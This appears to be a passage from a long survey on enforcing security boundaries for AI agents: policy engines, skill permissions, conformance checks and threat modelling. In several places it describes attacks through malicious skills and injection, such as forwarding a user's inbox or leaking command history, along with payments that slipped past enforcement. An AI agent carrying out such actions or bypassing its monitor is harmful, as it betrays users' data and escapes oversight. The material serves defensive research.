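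*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) tries to supply that missing information by building two kinds of test from written requirements. A floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling bounds what it may allow. For the support agent, a floor might contain a $20 refund on a fresh ticket, and a ceiling would exclude any unapproved refund that takes the total past $50. A solver then proves that the policy satisfies both for every request in the system's vocabulary, or returns a request that breaks one of them.

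The vocabulary itself can be wrong. In Vatsa and colleagues' running example, band members may download tracks from their album. If the vocabulary gives each user a role called "band member", members of any band can download the album, and every later check passes. A reviewer therefore has to catch the error when approving the vocabulary.

For rate limits, AutoCedar's special check confirms only that the rule names a counter and a threshold. The refund policy has a similar gap, because the solver treats `refundedSoFar` as an ordinary number. It can prove that the engine refuses a $40 request when `refundedSoFar` is 4000, but not that this number matches what the shop has refunded.

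### Permissions for skills

Skills are harder to govern than single tools because a skill brings its own instructions and scripts. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) base *SkillGuard* on Android's permission system. Each skill has a manifest that lists the capabilities it may need, such as reading files or posting to the web. The manifest marks each capability as allowed, denied or subject to the user's confirmation, and can add limits such as "only files in this workspace". Before every tool call, SkillGuard maps the call to a capability and checks that capability against the session's permissions.

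Shell commands need an extra step, since one command can read files, install software and contact a server. SkillGuard has a second language model read the command and any scripts it refers to, then list the capabilities they require. SkillGuard then applies fixed rules to that list, so its decision depends on the list being complete.

The researchers ran 50 skills, each with two malicious variants, on three coding agents. One variant blended the harmful instruction into the skill's normal work, and the other inserted it bluntly. With SkillGuard, successful attacks fell from 53 to 31 out of 150 for the blended variant, and from 55 to 27 for the blunt one. Completed legitimate tasks fell from 108 to 100 out of 124, and all eight losses came from one agent, Codex CLI. Token use rose by about a quarter on average.

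Pan and colleagues call these results a lower bound on protection, because their set-up automatically approved every permission a skill declared, and a real user might refuse some. That is plausible, but the test also made protection easier, because two of the researchers wrote each manifest by hand after studying the safe version of the skill. A stranger publishing a skill may take less care or lie, and how often declared permissions match the code is a separate question.

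Their error analysis describes attacks that SkillGuard missed. One told an email skill to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address. Forwarding needs the same permissions as sending, which the skill had properly declared, so SkillGuard had no basis for refusing. Another had a document-editing skill replace politically sensitive words, which requires only reading and writing files. The researchers suggest limiting network permissions to named domains. This would stop a skill from contacting an unknown server, but the forwarded emails would still go out through the approved email service. Blocking them would require a rule about recipients, and the right recipients depend on what the user asked for.

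*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as exceeding a skill's privilege if the user's request doesn't authorise it or if the skill can complete the task without it. One public skill tracks work sessions on the user's computer and draws a graph of them. It also sends a report, details of the machine and its command history to an outside Telegram account. A user who asked only to see the graph has not authorised sending any of this, but another user might want the report sent.

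SkillScope tests an action by running the skill twice on the same request, the second time without the action, and having a language model judge whether the task still succeeded. On 200 hand-labelled skills, it found 95 of the 100 with excess actions and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 100. It then flagged 6,590 of 68,312 public skills, or nearly 10 percent.

SkillScope also rewrites a skill so that an excess action runs only when the request calls for it. In tests, this cut excess actions from 472 to 54, and the agent still completed all 249 legitimate tasks. Deleting the actions instead left only 144 of those tasks working.

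However, SkillScope writes these conditions into the skill's instruction file, and the agent's own model decides whether each one applies. Wu and colleagues chose this because people phrase the same request in many ways that a rigid test in code would miss. Some of the remaining failures occurred because the agent overlooked the new condition among the surrounding text. SkillScope takes account of the task but gives up enforcement outside the model. Under the AWS and SANS guidance, its conditions are not controls.

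### Translating written rules into policy

Most companies already have their rules in prose, such as a refund policy for staff, and someone has to translate them into enforceable policy. AWS's service uses a language model to draft the policy in Cedar. Software then checks the draft against a list of the real tools and their parameters, looks for rules that allow everything or nothing, and uses the errors to guide corrections. AWS says this significantly improves accuracy but gives no figures.

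In *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026), models translated access requests like those employees send to a help desk, with accuracy ranging from 24.2% to 96.9%. Several were almost perfect on simple requests, but only the most capable handled abstract ones reliably. The test included small models and older ones such as GPT-4.1, so the lowest scores are a poor guide to what current leading models can do.

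Vatsa and colleagues compared generated policies with 200 reference policies and counted a match only if both allowed exactly the same requests. A model working directly from the prose requirements matched 132 (66.0%), and the same model inside AutoCedar matched 178 (89.0%). AutoCedar completed 197 of the 200 cases, so 19 of its policies passed every check but still differed from the reference. Real company rules may be harder, because a language model wrote the test requirements from tidy, structured specifications.

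Mistakes can also make a policy unusable. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model extract rules from airline and retail customer-service policies, and found structural defects in 36.7% of the airline candidate rules and 13.2% of the retail ones. For example, the instruction to authenticate a customer before any action became a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two that perform the authentication. Their compiler catches such defects by comparing each rule with the tools' definitions, without a solver or a second model.

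A well-formed rule can still be unworkable. Yu and colleagues replayed the rules over old transcripts and found that one from the development stage refused 95.9% of the calls to its tool in runs where the agent had completed the task properly. The shop could do the same with last month's tickets before switching on a new policy.

Compared with leaving the rules in the prompt, enforcing the surviving rules cut the share of data-changing calls that broke the written policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline agent, and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retail agent. These figures cover only the policy clauses that the researchers had encoded for scoring, and the company that developed the system also tested it.

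The same paper compares NOMOS with Progent, a 2025 system that has a language model write a policy for each user request. On 16 simulated banking tasks, attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time with no defence, 5.6% with Progent and never with NOMOS. The agent completed 79.2% of ordinary tasks with no defence, 62.5% with Progent and 70.8% with NOMOS. Most of Progent's failures came from requests such as "pay the bill", which don't name a recipient, so a policy written from the request couldn't specify the account number. NOMOS applied a rule from the bank's policy that allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or paid before. That rule also blocked the payment of one legitimate bill.

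The comparison is not quite neutral, because Yu and colleagues ran Progent with a fairly small model, and Progent's developers report a 1.0% attack rate across a wider set of tasks. Even NOMOS let through injected payments in 8 of 288 trials. As in the email-forwarding problem, the policy permitted these actions, because the payments went to people the user had paid before.

The hardest translation errors to find are rules that run normally but differ in meaning from the original sentence. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a rule that sends a message to the system, when in the original sentence it goes to the authors. Another rule turned a request for a person to act into an automatic action. To measure detection, the researchers planted 120 rules that were too broad, such as one covering a whole patient record when the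 sentence mentioned only one field. A check built to find overly broad rules caught 95.0% of them, but it doesn't look for other kinds of mistakes.

### What a policy file leaves out

People who favour design documents can accept nearly all of this and still object that a policy shows what the system allows but not why. If the policy file allows unlimited bulk refunds, a reviewer can't tell whether that was a choice or an oversight, just as with a missing check in the code. Vatsa and colleagues, who work on policy languages themselves, make a similar point when they write that one user reading another's record "is a defect only relative to a policy that the code never states".

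Writing the reason in a comment beside the rule would help, since it would at least be in the right file. But no engine evaluates comments, so they can go out of date like any other document. In AWS's discount example, the comment refers to "premium customers" while the rule tests for the "Platinum" tier, and the reader has to guess that these are the same people.

AutoCedar handles this better by keeping a log that links each rule to the sentence it came from and to the reviewer's approval. When the meaning of one sentence changes, only the parts that depend on it need new approval. A company that used it would still maintain a written statement of its intentions, though one tied much more closely to the code than a wiki page is.

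A policy file also can't show a path that never reaches the engine. AWS claims enforcement only for tool traffic that goes through its gateway. A bulk-refund script with its own copy of the payment key would bypass the engine, as it bypassed the refund tool's limit, and leave no entry in the engine's log. *Agenra*'s mathematical proofs similarly depend on every relevant action passing through the monitor.

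Giving the payment key only to the gateway fixes this, because the payment service then rejects every other program. But the policy file doesn't list which programs hold the key either, so someone has to check the shop's deployment settings and stored passwords. A data flow diagram would show the path from the script to the payment service if whoever drew it knew about the script.

Lastly, an engine will enforce a mistaken policy exactly as written. *Agenra* describes a policy for sending Alice the public fields of a private report. The original version checked that the content was public and that it was going to Alice, so the agent could also send her public material unrelated to the report. The designers added a rule that the content must come from the tool that removes private fields, but that tool would also accept an attacker's text as input, so they needed another rule about where its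 input came from. Stricter enforcement would not have closed either gap, because both were in what the policy required.

The shop could sensibly replace the "permission" field of its refund record with a link to the Cedar rule, so that it has one less description to keep up to date. It would still need to record why the limit is $50, which programs hold the payment key, and which code supplies the running total.

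## The case for comparing the design with a model extracted from the code

Even if the shop's boundary record and Cedar policy are both correct, another program could be sending refunds that neither covers. Supporters of a third approach want separate descriptions of what the team intended and what the code does. Software then compares the two descriptions, which engineers call a conformance check, and lists every mismatch. People decide whether the design or the code is wrong.

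In 1985, the US Department of Defense required a version of this comparison, done mostly by hand. Its standard for evaluating secure computers, known as the Orange Book, sorted systems into classes and repeated Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor. To reach B3, the second-highest class, a developer had to write a specification of the trusted computing base, show that the code was consistent with it, and match each element of the specification to an element of the system. A1, the highest class, also required a specification in formal notation, a mapping from it to the source code, and a report of the mapping's results.

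A1 developers also had to describe any internal mechanisms missing from the formal specification, so they had to explain even code with no counterpart in the design. Developers in both classes had to keep the documents and code consistent as the system changed.

Even at A1, the developer could use informal methods for the last step, showing that the code matched the specification. The standard left mathematical verification of the source code to a future class because experience with operating systems had shown that it was difficult. The later methods check much less than a proof would, but they are practical for ordinary teams.

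### Reflexion models

Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1995), in *Software Reflexion Models*, made the comparison quick enough to repeat several times in an hour. It has four steps:

1. An engineer draws a high-level model, with boxes for the parts of the system and arrows for the calls expected between them.
2. A tool extracts a source model from the code, such as a list of which function calls which.
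3. The engineer writes a mapping from functions to boxes. One line can cover many functions, for example by assigning every file with "pager" in its name to a box called Pager.
4. Another tool replaces each function in the list with its box, then compares the resulting arrows with the ones the engineer drew.

Let H be the set of arrows in the drawing, S the set of calls in the code, and m(f) the box or boxes that the mapping gives for function f. The arrows implied by the code are then

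M = { (a, b) : S contains a call (f, g) with a in m(f) and b in m(g) }

and the comparison has three possible results:

- **Convergences**, H ∩ M, are arrows in both the drawing and the code.
- **Divergences**, M \ H, are arrows in the code that nobody drew.
- **Absences**, H \ M, are arrows in the drawing with no matching call in the code.

In the main example, a developer who knew Unix memory systems well wanted to understand an unfamiliar one, NetBSD. It had about 250,000 lines of code, and the extracted list contained over 15,000 calls. The developer's mapping was seven lines long, and each comparison took 20 seconds to compute and display. One divergence showed the file system calling the pager directly. The developer looked at the calls involved and worked out that the file system had optimisations that relied on information from the pager, which anyone changing either part would need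 to know.

The mapping can take far more work. A Microsoft engineer who was planning to restructure Excel wrote nearly 1,000 mapping entries for more than a million lines of code and ran comparisons several times a day for four weeks. Murphy and colleagues also used the method to check two other systems against their designs. They found that one program broke its layering rules in a few places, while a 6,000-line subsystem at an industrial partner matched its design documents completely.

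Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan mainly intended reflexion models to help engineers understand code, not to enforce a structure. Their follow-up paper, *Extending and Managing Software Reflexion Models* (1997), describes the goal as exploiting the drift between documents and code rather than removing it.

### The support agent's design and its code

Suppose a developer at the shop has added a retry worker, a background program that takes refunds that timed out and sends them again by calling the payment service directly. The design document doesn't mention it. The document does show the refund tool writing every decision to an audit log, but nobody has written that code. The refund tool also updates the ticket's running total after each payment, as designed, but its limit tests only the amount of the current request. A comparison would give these results:

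| Connection | In the design | In the code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund tool to payment service | Yes | Yes | Convergence |
| Refund tool to running total | Yes | Yes | Convergence |
| Retry worker to payment service | No | Yes | Divergence |
| Refund tool to audit log | Yes | No | Absence |

The divergence is a way around the refund limit, and it could also result in a customer being paid twice. The shop could route the worker's requests through the refund tool, or decide that the worker is legitimate and give it its own boundary record. The comparison brings this choice to the shop's attention, but someone there has to make it.

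The missing log would be hard to notice by reading `refunds.py`, since nothing in the file suggests that one was planned. Without the log, the shop can't show who approved a disputed refund.

The comparison misses the faulty limit, which is the most serious of the three problems because any customer could exploit it. The refund tool does connect to the running total, so the table shows a convergence, but the method doesn't examine what the code does with the number. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their tool computes the result without using the meaning of either model. If the refund tool had not connected to the running total at all, the comparison would have reported an absence. To catch the faulty limit, the shop needs the two-refund test in its boundary record.

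The retry worker could also go unnoticed. If no line of the mapping covers its file, m(f) is empty and its calls produce no arrows. This is likely to happen with new files, the ones a reviewer most needs to know about. Engineers can ask the tool for a list of unmapped code, but it would be safer to end the mapping with a line that puts every remaining file in a box called "other code". Any call from that box to the payment service would then appear as a divergence. A script in a different repository, with its own copy of the payment key, would still not appear.

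### Checking threat-model diagrams at Microsoft

*Checking Threat Modeling Data Flow Diagrams for Implementation Conformance and Security* (Abi-Antoun, Wang and Torr, 2006) applied reflexion models to the data flow diagrams that Microsoft's teams drew for threat modelling. One large project had more than 1,400 such diagrams. The teams often drew how they thought the system worked, and a security analysis is less robust if the program has entry points that the diagram leaves out.

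The researchers' tool extracted calls from compiled Windows programs. Such programs reach files, settings and the network through standard system functions, so the researchers could put part of the mapping in a catalogue and reuse it across projects. For example, one rule treats a call to any function in a certain system library whose name starts with "Reg" as a connection to the Registry, the Windows settings database. A team building agents could write a similar catalogue for the libraries that call payment services, databases and MCP servers.

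Even the diagram for Minesweeper, a small game that came with Windows, omitted two entry points: the Registry and Game Explorer, which enforces parental controls.

The main trial used part of an operating system still under development. An early comparison produced 11 convergences, 44 divergences and 30 absences. There were so many differences largely because someone who didn't know the program had grouped its functions. An hour with the diagram's author and a few emails with another developer were enough to explain them all. The researchers then corrected the diagram, which showed three processes where there should have been one, regrouped some functions, and documented the remaining differences as expected or harmless. None of the 74 differences led to a change in the code. A raw count of mismatches is therefore a poor measure of how insecure a program is, at least until someone who knows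 the program has corrected the mapping.

One difference was that a process saved its settings by launching a second program, which wrote them to the Registry. This wasn't a security flaw, but the researchers thought the threat model should have mentioned it. Their tool detected the launch but not the arguments passed to the second program, so they had to read the code to find out what was happening.

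Users can override a finding and record the reason. The tool also saves the calls behind the finding and marks the override as suspicious if those calls change in a later version. The shop could use this to accept the retry worker's connection to the payment service for now, and the exception would come up for review again if a developer gave the worker another way to send money.

The tool copies trust boundaries from the design into the extracted diagram because it can't infer them from the code. It can report that a connection exists in only the design or only the code, but the people who draw the diagram still have to decide where trust changes. Two systems and a small game are also too few to show how often the method finds something important.

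### Checking what the code does with data

A connection can exist while the code mishandles the data that crosses it. *Checking security compliance between models and code* (Tuma, Peldszus and colleagues, 2022) tries to detect some of these errors in Java programs. It requires a more detailed diagram, in which the designer lists the assets (the pieces of data that matter), marks each one as confidential or not, and specifies where it originates and where it should end up. The designer also writes contracts for the processes that describe what they do to the assets.

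| Contract | What the process does | Is the output confidential? |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt or hash | Scrambles the asset | No |
| Decrypt | Recovers the original asset | Only if the input was |
| Join | Combines several assets | Yes, if any input was |
| Forward or copy | Passes the asset on | Only if the input was |

Finally, the designer marks attacker zones, the parts of the system where an attacker could read everything. Software follows the confidentiality labels through the diagram and reports any confidential asset that reaches an attacker zone. This can expose a leak in the design before anyone looks at the code.

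The paper's running example is Eclipse Secure Storage, which keeps passwords and other secrets for plugins in the Eclipse programming environment. If a stored secret is encrypted, the user may have to enter a master password. The designer would mark that password as confidential and give a decrypt contract to the process that uses it.

A tool builds what Tuma and colleagues call a program model from the code. It contains the program's classes, methods, parameters and calls, but leaves out most of the detail inside each method.

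#### Matching the diagram to the code

The mapping is semi-automatic. The software first compares names and counts two as a match if enough of their words are similar, so a process called `Get_Passwords` matches a method called `getPassword`. Since many methods can have similar names, it then checks whether a method's inputs and outputs fit the assets that flow into and out of the process. Lastly, it looks for calls or returned values that correspond to the arrows between processes.

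The user accepts, rejects or ignores each suggestion and adds at least one match that the software missed. The software then searches again with this new information. The process stops when the user finds a violation or can find no more matches.

Two of the researchers tested this on five open-source projects of about 1,200 to 28,000 lines of code: a small web shop, a cash-machine simulation, Eclipse Secure Storage, a cash-register system and a hospital records application called iTrust. In the first round, on average, 50.5% of the matches the software suggested were correct (precision), and it suggested 69.8% of all correct matches (recall). By the final round, average precision had risen to 87.2% and average recall to 92%.

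Matching the diagram to the code took two to five rounds per project. In an average round, the user accepted 7 suggestions, rejected about 10 and added two or three matches by hand. That number of decisions seems manageable, but the figures don't include how long they took. The people making them had also drawn the diagrams and worked out the correct matches themselves. They had reconstructed the diagrams partly from the code, which probably made the names easier to match. A developer with an old diagram and a program that other people have since edited would have a harder time. Each diagram also covered only part of what its program did, and the complete mapping for iTrust, the largest project, had only ten matches.

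#### Two kinds of check

Once the mapping exists, the first check tests whether the code implements the contracts. For encryption and decryption, it only looks for a call to a known cryptographic function in the process's methods. For joining and forwarding, it traces how data passes through those methods and compares the result with the flows in the design.

The researchers tested the check on two diagrams for Eclipse Secure Storage and two for iTrust. When the diagrams matched the code, the check raised no false alarms. They then added unimplemented contracts to the diagrams to see whether the check would report them as missing from the code.

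| Type of contract | Added | Detected | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt or decrypt | 200 | 189 | 11 | 0 | 100% | 94.5% |
| Forward or join | 232 | 152 | 80 | 39 | 79.6% | 65.5% |

All 11 misses in the first row came from one iTrust diagram. iTrust uses the same function to encrypt and decrypt, with a parameter to choose between them, but the check only looks for the function's name. The second row combines diagrams with very different results. The check found 67 of 81 missing contracts in one iTrust diagram but only 1 of 15 in an Eclipse diagram.

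Tuma and colleagues attribute the Eclipse result to two causes. The plugins are outside the program, so the software had to guess which data came from them. The program also represents many different assets as plain strings, but the check tells assets apart by their data type.

This second problem would probably be worse in an agent, because model output, tool arguments and tool results are mostly passed as text. In the support agent, a forward contract could state that the customer number in an order lookup comes from the ticket's own record. But if the model also supplies a customer number as a string, this kind of check could easily confuse the two. And no contract covers amounts of money, so the faulty refund limit would pass again.

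The second check uses the diagram to improve FlowDroid, an existing program for finding data leaks. FlowDroid reports any path from a list of sources, where secret data enters, to a list of sinks, where data can leave. Its standard lists are generic, so it also reports flows that the designers intended. Tuma and colleagues replaced the standard sources with ones derived from each project's diagram, and removed the sinks that the design allows for each asset.

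On average, false alarms fell by 62% for Eclipse Secure Storage and by 30% for iTrust. Both changes mattered, because changing only the sources made iTrust's false alarms rise almost fivefold. For the support agent, this could mean allowing order details to flow into the reply to the customer but not into a public error page.

As far as the researchers knew, neither project contained a real leak, so the experiment shows that using the design can reduce the number of warnings the analysis raises, but not whether the analysis would still catch the leaks that matter. The first check has a similar weakness, since the researchers created the violations by editing the diagrams instead of using mistakes developers had made. They also didn't use trust boundaries, although their diagrams can include them. The results support automated checks of encryption more strongly than checks of who may do what.

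### Generating the record from the code alone

Comparing two models requires someone to maintain the design, and teams often don't. Tuma and colleagues cite a study that found only 26% of open-source projects with design diagrams had ever updated them. A rival proposal is to drop the separate design and generate the record from the code whenever someone needs it.

This can work well in an emergency. Abi-Antoun and colleagues tried it on a Windows system for looking up internet addresses, after a security bulletin about it. The system's threat model referred to programs that no longer existed. Their tool produced an approximate diagram from the compiled code in a few minutes, and Microsoft's security experts agreed that it would be a useful first sketch. Following an unexpected connection in the diagram also revealed a call to a function with security loopholes. Finding this problem didn't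 require an accurate design, because the function's documentation already discouraged its use for that reason. The developers responsible agreed to take action.

Later tools produce more than a sketch. Code2DFD, an academic tool, extracts data flow diagrams with security annotations from Java applications made up of many small services. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* introduced a commercial agent that applies the same general idea using a language model. The agent reads a repository, writes a threat model for it, uses the threat model as context when searching for vulnerabilities, and proposes fixes. Where possible, it tries to reproduce a problem in an isolated environment before reporting it.

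The threat model gives a short overview of the project and details such as entry points, trust boundaries, risky components and assumptions about authentication. According to OpenAI, a first scan can take several hours, or several days for a large repository, and later scans are usually faster because they focus on changes. OpenAI's help page, *Codex Security*, still calls the product a research preview. It is available to ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu, Business and Pro users, and OpenAI bills the paid service by the amount of text the model processes.

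At launch, OpenAI reported that the system had scanned more than 1.2 million code changes in 30 days and identified 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity problems. It also reported that the false-positive rate had fallen by more than half during the test period. These vendor figures concern vulnerabilities, so a buyer can't use them to judge how many of the generated trust boundaries were right or how many were missing.

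#### When the extracted record repeats the mistake

The main objection is that a model extracted from the code makes a missing check look like part of the design. In the support agent's extracted diagram, the arrow from the retry worker to the payment service would look like any other arrow, and the audit log wouldn't appear. An extracted record for the refund tool might show the tool rejecting any refund above $50, which is an accurate summary of the faulty code. A reviewer who compared that record with the code would find no discrepancy.

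OpenAI's *threat-model* (2026), a skill for producing these documents, has Codex check a generated threat model for "actual runtime boundaries" and evidence in the source code. The check is a sensible protection against invented details, but it also ties the document more closely to what the program already does.

The objection is weaker for rules that apply to almost any program, like the ones built into Leath and Huang's scanner. A language model may flag a page with customer data that doesn't require a login, whatever the developers intended, but it is unlikely to infer that the shop meant its $50 limit to cover the whole ticket.

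Supporters reply that people can edit the draft. OpenAI's *Codex Security setup* tells users to review the generated threat model and update it to match their architecture, trust boundaries and business context. A payments manager who read "refuses any refund above $50" could change it to "refuses any refund that takes the ticket's total above $50". Codex would then have the revised rule as context for its next scan. If the repository already contains security guidance that is specific enough, the skill can use that instead of a generated model.

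This is a good reply, but making it means conceding much of the argument. Once the manager corrects the document, it contains something that the code does not, so the shop again has a separate statement of intent. The software has only saved the shop from writing the first draft. That is still useful, since having to start from nothing is probably one reason so many teams have no boundary records.

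Editing also depends on the reader noticing what is wrong. The faulty sentence about refunds is plausible, and the manager might approve it without considering that one ticket could have several small refunds. Missing items are even harder to notice. Shostack's student, for example, approved a generated diagram that had no trust boundaries. It would be safer for the manager to write down the few rules the business cares about before reading the draft.

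Another difficulty is that the same document both describes the system and guides the scanner. OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* advises users to edit it when findings miss the areas they care about or turn up where they don't expect them. Codex Security can also refine the threat model when a user changes a finding's severity. Suppose a developer marks the retry worker's direct payments as unimportant to clear a queue of warnings. The system might then treat those payments as acceptable in later scans, even though nobody with authority over refunds had agreed to them. Recording the reason for each override, as in Abi-Antoun and colleagues' tool, would make such a decision easier to find and reverse.

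The shop could combine the two approaches by generating a first draft from the code, having the payments team correct it, and saving the result as the approved design. After each change to the code, a tool would extract a new model and compare it with the approved design. The tool must never update the approved design by itself, because the two would then agree even when the code was wrong.

### Calls that the code doesn't determine

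All of these methods face an additional problem with agents. In ordinary code, a developer writes a call from one function to another, and static analysis can find that call without running the program. In an agent, static analysis can find the list of tools and the code that runs whichever one the model names, but it can't determine which tools the model will choose for a particular ticket, in what order, or with what arguments.

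Older programs have a milder form of the same problem. Abi-Antoun and colleagues' tool could detect that one program launched another, but not what the second program was launched to do. Tuma and colleagues' leak analysis needed a complete list of the classes involved to handle Java code that looks up classes by name. It also couldn't follow everything in iTrust, because the application builds some of its pages while running.

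An extracted model can still show the limits of what an agent might do. If the support agent's list contains only a lookup tool and a refund tool, the diagram should have an arrow from the runtime to each, and the reviewer can assume that the language model may call them in any order. A third arrow, to a bulk-refund tool, would be a clear divergence. Extraction works less well when an agent connects to new MCP servers or loads new skills while it runs, because the code for those tools may not be in the repository. The agent then relies on little more than the tools' descriptions, and checking whether they are true requires a separate kind of checking tool.

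Runtime traces fill in part of what is missing. A trace is a log of what the program did, and the shop can map its entries to the boxes in the design just as it maps functions. Abi-Antoun and colleagues suggested observing data flows while running test scenarios to get more precise information than their tool could extract. Tuma and colleagues describe an existing method, by Jasser, that extracts a system's behaviour from the running program and checks it against security rules for the architecture.

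In an invented trace for one support ticket, the second payment reached the customer, but the payment service's reply was lost, so the retry worker sent the money again.

| Time | Program | Event | Total paid on the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Refund tool | Approves and sends $30 | $30 |
| 10:05 | Refund tool | Approves and sends $30; no reply arrives | $60 |
| 10:09 | Retry worker | Sends $30 without approval | $90 |

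A comparison of connections would report the third line, because the design has no arrow from the retry worker to the payment service. The second line uses a permitted connection, so its fault can only be found by checking the rule that a ticket's total may not exceed $50 without a manager's approval. A checker given that rule can add up the payments and report the refund at 10:05. The trace includes the actual amounts, which the diagrams lacked, so this check can expose the faulty limit that every comparison of connections missed.

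However, a trace includes only what happened during the recording. If no refund timed out that week, the retry worker would not appear. An expected connection might also be missing only because no customer had needed it. Static extraction is better at finding calls that could happen but haven't yet. The shop can partly make up for this by making a refund time out on purpose in a test system, so that the retry worker appears in the trace before a real customer is paid twice.

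## Whether written boundaries make security reviews better

A boundary record might help a reviewer find the support agent's faulty refund limit, or it might only repeat what a careful reading of the code would have shown. It could also help newcomers find their way around the code, or help the people involved agree on what the system should do. Researchers have measured some of the benefit to newcomers, but the evidence on finding flaws is weaker, and there is hardly any on agreement. None of the experiments and field studies on diagrams and threat modelling described here involved AI agents.

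### Helping newcomers understand the code

*How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis* (Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct experiment. The 24 participants were master's students on a software security course in Hamburg, with little experience of reading Java and about a year of work experience on average. Each student analysed two similar open-source Java applications, a week apart, using the source code and a short written description. For one of the applications, they also had a data flow diagram with notes about security features, and links from items in the diagram to the lines of code that proved they existed. The researchers randomly assigned which students had the diagram in the first week.

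The students answered six questions about each application and had to point to code that supported each answer.

| Measure | Average without diagram | Average with diagram |
|---|---|---|
| All answers, out of 9 | 4.79 | 6.75 |
| Which services does this one connect to? (out of 2) | 0.88 | 1.75 |
| Are those connections encrypted? (out of 2) | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| Do all the business services check authorisation? (out of 2) | 1.29 | 1.58 |
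| Which service handles authorisation? (out of 1) | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Supporting evidence, out of 9 | 3.08 | 2.71 |
| Time taken | 34 minutes | 35 minutes |

Answers improved by 41% overall, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0025). Most of the improvement came from questions that required knowledge of particular Java libraries. To find a service's connections in the code, students had to recognise several ways of making a connection, but in the diagram they only had to follow the arrows. The diagram made almost no difference to answers to the question about which service handles authorisation, probably because that service had "auth" in its name.

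The diagram did not help students find evidence. Their scores were slightly lower with it, though the difference could easily be chance. Schneider and colleagues emphasise that students who said they used the links to code in more than half of the tasks scored about four times as high on evidence as those who said they used them less. But students chose whether to use the links, so the more careful ones may have used them more. The researchers also used the links as the answer key for marking evidence, so a student who copied the right link would score. The result mainly shows that links help people who follow them, which is still a reason to make them easy to follow. One student suggested making them clickable in the diagram.

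This experiment is better evidence that diagrams help people understand code than that written boundaries improve security reviews. The diagrams were of the kind that Code2DFD extracts from source code, so they showed what each application did, not what its designers intended. Students could also often read the answers to the questions off the diagram. In the support agent's case, such a diagram would probably help a newcomer notice the retry worker's connection to the payment service sooner. The experiment didn't test whether they would realise that the connection breaks a rule.

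Missing checks are particularly hard to show. In the encryption question, none of the connections were encrypted. Students with the diagram were better at saying so, but hardly anyone in either condition could support the answer with evidence. A missing encryption label could mean that someone looked and found no encryption, or that nobody looked. Schneider and colleagues consider this the hardest open problem with such diagrams. A boundary record can avoid this ambiguity by stating that a check doesn't exist.

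### Finding flaws

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015), 57 master's students used STRIDE to search for threats in a system for publishing digital newspapers. They had about 50 pages of documentation, including architecture diagrams and 30 use cases. In the first two years of the study, 41 students in 10 teams analysed a design with no security mechanisms. In the third year, 16 students analysed a similar design that already had authentication and authorisation, to see whether the results would carry over.

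Scandariato and colleagues concluded that STRIDE is easy enough to learn but takes a lot of time, and that analysts using it still overlook many threats. A completed threat model therefore doesn't prove that a team has considered everything. The study can't show what the documents contributed, because every team had them and used STRIDE.

An industrial case study, *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), compared one team using STRIDE with another using eSTRIDE, a variant that guides analysts towards a shorter list of threats.

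| | STRIDE team | eSTRIDE team |
|---|---|---|
| Threats documented | 27 | 13 |
| Judged correct | 12 | 13 |
| Lacking enough information to judge | 15 | 0 |
| Judged incorrect | 0 | 0 |
| Correct threats per hour | 3 | 2.6 |

With one team per method, the small difference in speed means little. The 15 unclear entries are more informative. In these, the STRIDE team had left out either how an attack would happen or which weakness it would exploit, although the researchers did not think the team had been careless. Someone who wasn't at the meeting would have trouble using such an entry. For the support agent, "someone tampers with the running total" would be a poor entry because it omits how the attack happens. A developer would know what to test if the entry were "two refunds at the same moment both read the old total".

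Someone also has to decide which threats on a long list of possible ones are real. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), an experiment plan published before the results, proposes to study whether diagrams and language models help people make that judgement. None of the earlier experiments it reviews had looked at this.

The best evidence from a workplace comes from New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computer systems. Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2018), in *The Battle for New York*, taught threat modelling to 25 of its staff, more than a third of the workforce. They used Center of Gravity, a method from military strategy. Each person identifies the one asset their work depends on most, lists what it needs to keep functioning, works out how someone could exploit a failure, and writes a defence plan. After an hour of teaching,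 the participants took an average of 37 minutes to apply the method to their own jobs.

The participants proposed 147 protective measures in total. They said 33% were new, 31% would improve existing defences, and 36% were already in place. Two senior managers judged that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats they described, but that only 16 were detailed enough to implement immediately. After 30 days, 20 participants were still using the method regularly.

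The organisation then carried out some of the plans. Over 120 days, the new defences blocked 541 intrusion attempts and stopped attackers from taking over five privileged accounts. Staff also found and fixed three vulnerabilities in public web servers. Stevens and colleagues counted only events recorded by defences that participants had proposed, in places the organisation had not monitored before, so it seems fair to credit those defences with the results.

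It's harder to credit threat modelling itself, because there was no comparison group. The same staff might have thought of the same measures if a manager had given them two hours to list weak points however they liked. The participants were also volunteers who knew what the researchers hoped to find. The exercise covered a whole organisation's defences, with little attention to whether a particular program enforced a particular rule.

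Thirteen participants reported nothing new from the exercise. Seven of them said that the method only rearranged ideas they already used, which is roughly what sceptics of design documents would expect from experienced reviewers. But twelve participants, nearly half the group, said the exercise revealed capabilities, needs or weaknesses that they had never considered. One of them, an administrative assistant, realised what the wide-open permissions on a wiki and a shared drive could lead to.

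Writing boundaries down can also direct attention away from flaws. Threat modelling tends to identify more threats than a team can handle, and Van Landuyt and Joosen list explicit trust boundaries as one way analysts reduce the number, by no longer considering certain threats inside the boundary. If the shop drew a boundary around "our own background programs" and assumed that everything inside it was safe, nobody would examine the retry worker. The record could state the assumption and which code it covers, to make this easier to catch.

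### Agreeing on what the system should do

None of these studies measured whether a team agreed more after writing its boundaries down, though agreement is often what supporters of design documents care about most.

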